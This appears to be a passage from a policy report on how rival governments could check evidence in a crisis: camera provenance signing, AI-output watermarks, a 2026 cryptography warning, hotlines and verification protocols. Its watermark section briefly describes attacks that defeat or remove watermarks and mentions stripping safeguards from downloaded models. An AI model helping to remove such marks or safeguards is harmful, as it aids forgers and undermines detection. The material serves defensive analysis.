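| When did the photographer take it? | No later than the trusted timestamp, if there is one |
| Where? | Where the camera's navigation receiver placed it, which may be wrong |
| Did Orland's soldiers burn the post? | Nothing |

Kestria could dress its own agents in Orland uniforms, have them burn the customs post and photograph them with a new camera that records provenance. The photo would pass every check because the camera did take it. Kestria could also photograph a screen showing an AI image. Some Sony cameras also record depth, which helps a newsroom detect that a supposed photo of a battlefield is a photo of a flat screen.

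A stolen key is harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues describe the same weakness in email, where a message from a hijacked account passes the technical checks on its sender because it comes from that account. A forged order signed with a key stolen from Orland's army would be more dangerous than an unsigned one, since Vesk would have a technical reason to believe it.

Timestamps show that a file existed by a certain time, but not that it was new. Kestria could have an old, unsigned photograph of Orland's troops timestamped today. A sensor can show that a record is new by including in it a random number that a public service released a minute earlier, much as a kidnapper's photograph includes that day's newspaper. Nobody could have known the number before its release, so the sensor must have signed the record after that.

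### Marks on AI output

Google's SynthID, the watermark that exposed several of the fakes from the 2026 Iran war, makes tiny changes across an image that a matching detector can find. Text is harder to mark because it offers fewer places to hide a pattern. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a simple scheme in 2023 in which a secret rule divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the AI model favours the half called "green". About half the words in ordinary writing would be green, so the chance that at least 140 words in a 200-word document would be green is less than one in ten million. But the chance that at least 14 words in a 20-word military order would be green, the same proportion, is about 6%. The forgeries that most worry a general staff may therefore be too short to mark reliably.

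Forgers can also damage a watermark. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo presented an attack on image watermarks that reduced the detection rate of the best scheme they tested to 43%.

A competent provocateur could avoid watermarks by using a generator that doesn't add them. As Zhang and colleagues point out, people who download a model can remove its safeguards. They can generally also remove a watermark that the surrounding software adds. Watermarks therefore mostly catch hoaxers and careless propagandists. Catching them is still useful, because having fewer crude fakes to deal with in a crisis gives analysts more time for the others. But finding no watermark should not reassure Vesk about a file from a foreign intelligence service.

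A watermark can even help people deny real evidence. If someone uses an AI tool to sharpen a genuine photograph of an atrocity, the result may carry a watermark, and the perpetrators can cite it as proof that the atrocity never happened. The photographer's signed original would be the best rebuttal.

The company that runs a watermark usually controls the detector, so a general staff checking a secret recording might have to send it to a foreign company and trust the reply.

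### Adoption, law and a failed camera

Leica began selling the first camera with built-in Content Credentials in 2023, and Google added them to photographs from its Pixel 10 phones in 2025. Most people who photograph a war still use older or cheaper phones.

Platforms do not always preserve or display provenance data, so a ministry may receive a file without it even when the camera attached it correctly. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was artificial. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that provenance and watermark checks depend on institutions cooperating, which current rules do not ensure.

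Lawmakers have begun to require some of this cooperation. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect. It also requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it, with some exceptions. The Act's original text applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks. A California law passed in 2025 bars large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data, starting in January 2027.

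None of these rules would restrain a provocateur like Kestria. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and that exclusion would cover an intelligence service's own forgery tools. Labelling laws can still reduce the amount of unlabelled AI content circulating publicly during a crisis, and they give platforms a reason to keep the credentials that honest photographers attach.

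Signing can also fail inside the camera. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its credentials service for the Z6III after a photographer found that the camera would put a valid signature on a picture it had not taken. Nikon then revoked the certificates. Revoking certificates also removes a reason to trust the genuine photographs signed under them. During a crisis, that could discredit the best evidence available.

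### Why would a rival trust the keys?

If Orland's government signs all its public statements and Vesk already has the government's public key, Kestria can't easily publish a threat in Orland's name. Vesk can use the signature even if it doesn't trust Orland to be honest, because the signature shows who made the statement, whether or not the statement is true.

Trust matters much more when the evidence is about what Orland's army is doing. A satellite image signed by Orland shows only that Orland vouches for it. Trust in an image signed by a foreign company depends on the company's honesty and on its government, which might pressure the company. C2PA's trust list has a similar problem. An 11-member steering committee governs the organisation, and most of its members have been American companies. A government hostile to the United States could reasonably want a different list, and then a picture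 might count as trusted in one capital but not another.

Arms controllers worked on this problem during the Cold War. The United States wanted to place seismic sensors in the Soviet Union to enforce a ban on underground nuclear tests. Soviet officials would want to read everything the sensors sent, in case they were being used for spying, and the Americans would want proof that nobody had altered the readings. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked out how signatures could satisfy both. The sensor sends its readings unencrypted so the host country can read them, and signs them so that any changes can be detected.

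The host still has to worry that the Americans might keep a copy of the sensor's key and use it to forge evidence of a Soviet test. Simmons proposed that each side, and possibly a neutral third party, install its own key, so that a reading would count only if every signature was valid.

Orland and Vesk could put cameras at the river on the same terms. Kestria would then have to obtain both countries' keys or deceive the cameras. But it could still cut the cable, and a feed that cut out at midnight might frighten Vesk more than having no camera. The two governments would need to agree in advance on how to respond if the feed is lost, such as by sending a joint patrol.

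Shared archives would help with older evidence. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests worldwide runs more than 300 stations, signs their data and shares it with its member states, so no government has to rely on another's account of what a station recorded. A similar archive of satellite images would let Vesk compare tonight's picture of the river with last month's. Because several capitals would hold copies, a forger could not quietly replace them all.

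Governments often refuse to share satellite images because the images reveal what their satellites can see. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) list content provenance and watermarks among measures that could reduce misunderstandings between states, but they note that states avoid agreements that expose too much about their abilities. Hashes can limit this exposure. Every evening, a satellite operator can combine the hashes of a million images into a single hash and publish it without revealing anything about the pictures. To prove later that a particular image was in the set, the operator has to release only that image and about 20 hashes.

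The published hash proves that the operator had the image by that evening, before it knew what the next day's dispute would be about, but not that the image is genuine. A dishonest operator could register one version with boats on the riverbank and one without, then reveal whichever suited it. To prevent this, the rules would have to allow only one entry per satellite pass, and inspectors would have to check the number of entries against the satellite's known orbit.

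Shoker and colleagues also argue that voluntary measures can start small and grow into formal rules, which suits rivals who barely trust each other. Orland and Vesk could begin by exchanging public keys and registering hashes of footage from a few border cameras. They would need to do this before a crisis, because a key first received during one could have come from Kestria.

### The December 2026 cryptography warning

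All these schemes assume that nobody can work out a private key from the public one. That assumption now looks less safe for some systems in use. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and urged a faster move to the US government's post-quantum standards. These standards are designed to resist quantum computers and rest on different mathematics, which the findings do not affect.

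The statement does not mention signatures, so whether they are exposed has to be inferred. The best public clues come from advice that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, had issued three days earlier. It told operators of sensitive government systems to "find and remove" several cryptographic methods, as Matishak and Martin (2026) put it in *Feds*. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda noticed that these included common methods based on 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA, an older method that is also widely used. Valsorda (2026) concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

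After receiving a briefing, Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, told people in a post to assume that RSA was affected too (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

If Valsorda is right, the problem also affects Content Credentials. The docs.rs software documentation page *Enum c2pa::SigningAlg* lists the seven signature methods that version 1.0 of the standard allowed. One of them, Ed25519, uses a 256-bit curve, and another, ES256, usually does.

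| Signature methods in C2PA 1.0 | Based on | Valsorda's reading of the NSA's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519, and ES256 as usually used | 256-bit elliptic curves | Probably broken or much weaker |
| ES384 and ES512 as usually used | Larger elliptic curves | Not singled out; P-384 may do for now |
| PS256, PS384 and PS512 | RSA | May do for now |

None of the seven is designed to resist attack by a quantum computer. An attacker who could calculate a camera's private key from its certificate could sign any fake as that camera, and the fake would pass all the foreign ministry's checks. Nobody has publicly shown that this is possible. Valsorda suggests that the attack may be barely practical and too expensive for most organisations, but a state intelligence service might be able to afford it.

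Switching to new keys will not be enough. As Valsorda notes, authentication is secure only once a system no longer accepts any vulnerable key. Even if every photographer in Vesk bought a new camera, Kestria could forge a picture that appeared to come from an old camera as long as the ministry's software still accepted signatures from old cameras.

A court or historian may need to check a photograph from 2026 many years later, when its signature could be easy to forge. An archive can protect the file by adding a new timestamp with a post-quantum signature, but it has to do so before anyone can forge the original signature. A timestamp added in 2028 shows only that the file existed by 2028. Copies held by several independent archives would still be good evidence even if every old signature could be forged.

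False denials may become a problem sooner than forgeries. A government incriminated by a genuine signed photograph could now claim that someone used the secret weaknesses to forge the signature. Outsiders would struggle to refute this while the methods stay secret. The claim could sound especially plausible coming from a rival of the United States, because Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses before they told the public. Publishing the methods would settle some of these arguments, but forgers could then use the methods too.

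### When the evidence is unsigned

Most genuine evidence from wars has no credentials. It comes from old phones, security cameras, messaging apps, captured papers and intercepted calls. Some witnesses also have good reason to remove data about themselves and their location. Iranians whose phones were searched at checkpoints in January 2026, for example, would have had such a reason.

A missing credential is stronger evidence that a record is fake when a larger share of genuine records carry one. Suppose half of the pictures of a certain kind are genuine and no fake has valid credentials.

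| Share of genuine pictures with credentials | Chance that a picture without them is genuine |
|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

If only 2% of genuine pictures have credentials, a picture's lack of them barely changes the 50% estimate. Treating missing credentials as a warning sign would mean dismissing nearly all genuine pictures. As more people buy newer phones, it would also become harder for those who can't afford them to be believed.

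A satellite company that signed every image would be near the bottom of the table. If Vesk saw an unsigned image bearing the company's name, like those posted in 2026 with stolen MizarVision logos, it could reject the image and ask the company for the signed version. Kestria's recording is near the top. Nobody expects a spy's secret recording of a general to carry credentials, so Vesk would learn almost nothing from their absence.

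## Can governments check with each other in time?

Vesk's general staff could also ask Orland directly. In 2008, one telephone call to the real Indian foreign minister exposed the hoaxer who had threatened Pakistan. But a hotline, a standing direct channel for use in a crisis, is only useful if somebody answers it, Vesk knows who is speaking, and Vesk has some reason to believe them.

### Who picks up?

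During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow relied on ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages arrived many hours late (Miller, *Nuclear Hotlines*, 2020). The hotline that opened on 30 August 1963 cut transmission to minutes. It began as a teleprinter link that carried only text. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the two governments feared that leaders on a telephone would depend too much on rapid translation. With text, they could read a message carefully before replying. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up the link, each side writes in its own language.

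Military staff ran the hotline's American terminal, in the Pentagon, and civilians ran the one in Moscow. Neither group could reply on its leader's behalf. They had to translate each message, get it to the head of government and wait for a reply, so the hotline suits a crisis that lasts hours better than a warning that leaves fifteen minutes to respond.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow worked well on 8 June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American carrier aircraft were heading for the scene. President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that they were going only to investigate, and Soviet ships nearby could watch what they did. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting. Johnson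 responded by moving the US 6th Fleet closer to Syria. Miller points out that a hotline can calm or inflame a crisis, depending on what people send.

Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have also had Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange the notices that arms control agreements require, such as warnings of missile tests. A radar operator who already knows about a test is less likely to mistake it for an attack.

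India and Pakistan have a telephone line between their armies' directors general of military operations, which was useful in May 2025 once both sides wanted to stop fighting. After India's strikes on 7 May, India's director general, Rajiv Ghai, tried to explain them to his Pakistani counterpart. By Ghai's account, the Pakistani side brusquely refused and warned of a severe response. On 10 May, according to India's foreign secretary, the Pakistani officer called at 3.35 pm Indian time, and the two agreed to stop firing at 5 pm. American officials had also been calling both governments, and India and Pakistan disagree about how much that mattered.

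India and Pakistan handled a simpler case badly in March 2022. India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan and took two days to admit it publicly. Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately.

The main doubt about the channels between the United States and China is whether Beijing will answer. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, China's military refused a call from US defence secretary Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues cite one researcher's explanation that Chinese officers want above all to avoid blame for a mistake. China's defence minister also declined to meet Austin in November 2024, ending a year of renewed talks (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). Sources differ on what counts as a hotline. The Arms Control Association lists one between the two countries that opened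 in 1998, while Dumbacher writes that Washington has a hotline with Moscow but not with Beijing.

### What works in late 2026

Most public evidence about these channels comes from the governments that run them. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said in June 2026 that the hotlines with Washington worked and that Russia would keep its agreements on missile launches and large exercises, the Russian news site Life.ru reported. Another deputy minister said in October that Russia's emergency channel with NATO worked too, according to the state broadcaster RT. These lines can be open even when the governments barely talk. Ryabkov had said in September that Russia and the United States had no dialogue on strategic stability, according to Sputnik's *Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Says No Dialogue With US on Strategic Stability* (2026).

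Contacts between the American and Chinese militaries have improved. By early September the American commander in the Pacific had held a first bilateral meeting with the head of China's Eastern Theatre, which faces Taiwan, according to China.com. Later that month the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible" (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). In mid-November the Russian magazine Profile, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that divisions within the American administration were slowing work on the memorandum. Naval and air safety talks followed in Shanghai, but China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative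 Agreement* (2026) does not mention a signing.

| Channel | Who uses it | Latest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline | Heads of government | Russia said in June 2026 that it worked |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Officials who exchange notices | Russia says it is keeping the agreement on launches; little is public about the centres themselves |
| India–Pakistan military line | Directors general of military operations | Used to arrange the ceasefire of May 2025 |
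| US–China military channels | Defence officials and commanders | Regular meetings in autumn 2026, but a record of unanswered calls |

Governments set up several of these lines only after a crisis had shown the need for one. Orland and Vesk may not have one, and by midnight it is too late to set one up.

### What is a denial worth?

If Vesk asks Orland whether its army is about to cross the river, Orland will say no whether or not it is about to attack. Suppose Orland always denies the plan if it is innocent and denies it 95% of the time if it is guilty. If Vesk put the chance of an attack at 80% after hearing the recording, a denial lowers that only to 79%.

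To change Vesk's mind, Orland has to do something an attacker would find hard to copy. The table uses invented figures and starts from 80% each time.

| What Orland does | How often, if it is innocent | How often, if it is about to attack | Vesk's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies the plan | 100% | 95% | 79% |
| Agrees to an immediate inspection of its riverbank | 80% | 10% | 33% |
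| Refuses the inspection | 20% | 90% | 95% |
| Pulls its boats back from the river | 60% | 3% | 17% |

A government planning to attack at dawn would avoid an inspection, which would expose its preparations, and would keep its boats at the river. Agreeing to an inspection therefore lowers Vesk's estimate of the chance of attack even before the inspection takes place, and finding no boats at the river would lower it further.

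The request can also backfire. Orland might be innocent but have a new radar on the riverbank that it doesn't want Vesk to see. If it refuses, Vesk becomes more certain that an attack is coming. Vesk could ask for something less intrusive, such as an observation flight. Shoker and colleagues mention the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly over each other's territory to collect data on military activities.

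A stand-down is a different problem because pulling troops back leaves Orland less protected if Vesk is planning an attack. The two armies could withdraw in small steps, each waiting to see the other move, but that takes time.

Asking Orland about the recording could also expose Vesk's source. If the recording is genuine and Vesk plays it to Orland, Orland learns that someone near its commander is a spy and can change its plan. Vesk could keep the recording secret and ask only whether any of Orland's units will move before dawn. This protects the source, but then Orland can't point out that its commander was at a wedding when he supposedly gave the order.

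A third government can help, as peacemakers did in the laboratory game and as the American secretary of state did in 2008. It may have its own satellites, and both rivals may accept its images even when neither would accept the other's. But it has to persuade them that it is not a provocateur itself.

### Proving who is calling

Officials used to treat a familiar voice as a rough check on a caller's identity. The 1963 link relied on tapes of random characters instead. Each government prepared tapes for its own messages and delivered copies to the other side through the embassies. The sender's machine scrambled a message with the tape and the receiver's machine unscrambled it with an identical one, so a forger without the tape could send only gibberish.

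The cryptography warning of December 2026 makes this old method more attractive. The two sides shared their secret in advance by courier, so they did not depend on the public-key methods that the NSA now wants operators to remove.

Orland and Vesk could protect a voice or video call in a similar way:

1. They exchange a secret key in person before any crisis.
2. When someone calls in the name of Orland's commander, Vesk replies with a new random number.
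3. Orland's equipment uses the key, the number and the exact text of its message to calculate a short code.
4. Vesk does the same calculation and accepts the message only if the codes match.

A cloned voice doesn't help Kestria at any step. Kestria can't replay an old message because of the random number. It also can't pass Vesk's number to the real Orland, collect a valid code and attach that code to a different message, because the text is part of the calculation.

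This kind of code convinces Vesk but not its allies, because Vesk has the same key and could have calculated the code itself. To convince outsiders, Orland would need a digital signature that only Orland can make.

Even a perfect check can verify only the equipment, not whether the person using it has authority to speak. The caller could be a rebellious general, or an honest officer whose superiors have not told him about the attack. Shoker and colleagues count confusion about who authorised a decision among the main communication problems AI creates. They also point out that among three major military powers, one may have reason to exploit crisis communication between the other two.

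The simplest protection is a rule that recipients don't act on a threat or order until they have confirmed it through the agreed channel. Pakistan and India had agreed in 2004 to set up a line between the top officials of their foreign ministries, and such a rule might have ended the 2008 scare without American help. A provocateur could cut the line, so the two sides also need a backup, such as the radio circuit that the 1963 link had in case its cable failed.

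### The video that never appeared

Sometimes a government can expose a fabrication before anyone sees it. On 3 February 2022, three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, American officials said that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext. John Kirby, the Pentagon's spokesman, described a graphic video with corpses, actors playing mourners, and pictures of destroyed places and military equipment. His description sounds more like staged footage than a deepfake, although the Lieber Institute's article discusses the video as one.

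The officials released no footage, documents or intercepted messages. When Associated Press reporter Matt Lee asked State Department spokesman Ned Price for evidence, Price replied that the information he had just declassified was the evidence. Publishing more might have exposed the source. Deputy national security adviser Jonathan Finer acknowledged that Washington was not certain Russia would go through with the plan.

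No video matching the description appeared. Russia may have dropped it because of the disclosure, or it may have been only one of several options. The intelligence may also have been partly wrong. Hitoshi Nasu writes in the Lieber Institute's article that the disclosures "arguably paid off" by countering Russia's story and making a pretext harder to find. That is a fair judgement, but nobody outside the Kremlin can test it, and Russia invaded anyway. The crude videos that appeared that month suggest that Russia had not entirely given up on staged evidence.

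The same tactic should work better against an outsider's deception. If an ally learned of Kestria's plan and warned Vesk on Monday, Vesk would be suspicious of the recording when it appeared on Tuesday. The ally could show its proof privately to Vesk's intelligence service instead of asking the public to trust it. But if Orland really intended to attack, it could use the tactic too. It could announce that someone was about to forge an order in its commander's name, and Vesk might then ignore a genuine one.

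### What waiting would cost

Most other proposals try to give governments more time or a better way to use it. They interrupt different steps between seeing fabricated evidence and acting on it, and they have different drawbacks if the attack turns out to be real.

| Proposal | Link it breaks | Cost if the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| Time to validate intelligence before a nuclear strike | Acting before checking | Some weapons, or a chance to limit the damage |
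| Agreed pause before retaliation | Acting before checking | Ground and forces lost during the pause |
| Joint verification team | Believing the fake, or blaming the wrong party | Hours of delay and exposed secrets |
| Multilateral crisis network | Acting before checking | Little, though the attacker can use it to lie |
| Sharing reports of AI incidents | Blaming the wrong party | Little, but the attacker gains a plausible excuse |

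Dumbacher suggests that Congress or the White House could require future presidents to consult congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike, or set aside time for intelligence officers to validate the information behind the decision. She would put accuracy before speed, which would be riskier for a country with a small arsenal. The consultation rule would help if a forged plan persuaded a president to strike first. It would not apply if the president believed missiles were already on their way, since the launch would then count as retaliation. She also wants participants in critical national security calls to consider only verified and unaltered data, which would stop a fake where officials might otherwise believe it.

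For conventional forces, the value of a pause depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the attack is real and f the chance that the pause exposes a fake. L is what Vesk loses by waiting if the attack is real, and W is the cost of an unnecessary war. Waiting is better when

(1 − p) × f × W > p × L.

With p at 80% and f at 75%, Vesk should wait if it would lose more than about 5.3 times as much in an unnecessary war as it would by waiting. That is probably true if waiting would lose it a few bridges, but perhaps not if it would lose the whole valley. Vesk can make waiting less risky by reinforcing its own bank, which reduces L.

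If Vesk announces a pause publicly, a real attacker also learns how long it has. Vesk could limit this risk by pausing only its own attacks across the border, so that its troops could still defend themselves at once. If Orland adopted the same rule, each side would have less reason to fear a sudden attack by the other, the fear that drives the spiral.

Joint verification needs preparation. Orland and Vesk would have to decide who is on call overnight, how a mixed patrol would cross the lines safely and what it could inspect. Even Poland and Ukraine, which are friends, never managed a joint inquiry into the missile at Przewodów. The Modern Diplomacy article on South Asia proposes that India and Pakistan use hotlines to report suspected deepfakes and check the facts together. A hotline could have quickly dealt with a public falsehood such as the claim that Karachi's port had been destroyed,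 which Pakistan could have disproved with live pictures. A forgery delivered by a spy would be harder to check jointly, because the deceived government would have to reveal what it had received.

Ordinary hotlines connect two capitals, but a fabricated provocation involves at least three parties. The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed CATALINK, a network that would let the leaders of several nuclear-armed states exchange secure messages even if ordinary communications failed. Its designers favour open technology that every member can inspect, so nobody has to trust another country's equipment. Miller cites warnings that the Washington–Moscow hotline might not survive anything beyond a very limited nuclear exchange, so a sturdier network would help leaders stop a war as well as avoid one. A shared network would also let a third state say quickly that a suspicious missile or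 drone was its own. But the provocateur might also be a member and use the network to support its story.

Confidence-building measures, steps that rivals take in advance to reduce misunderstanding, require little of governments during a crisis. Shoker and colleagues discuss sharing reports of incidents involving AI, which could help a government recognise an AI agent acting without orders. Their workshop did not settle what would count as an incident or how to ensure accurate reporting. A state planning an attack would have a strong reason to file a false report.

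Talks on military AI have concentrated on who may launch nuclear weapons. In November 2026 Russia, China and the United States were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026). At their summit in Shenzhen the following week, the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Messmer (*What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, 2025) wants every nuclear-armed state to adopt the pledge by Xi Jinping and Joe Biden to keep AI out of launch decisions. A forgery could still deceive the humans who make those decisions. Messmer also recommends talks about AI in early-warning systems, where it might give leaders more time to check an alarm but might also produce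 a false one.
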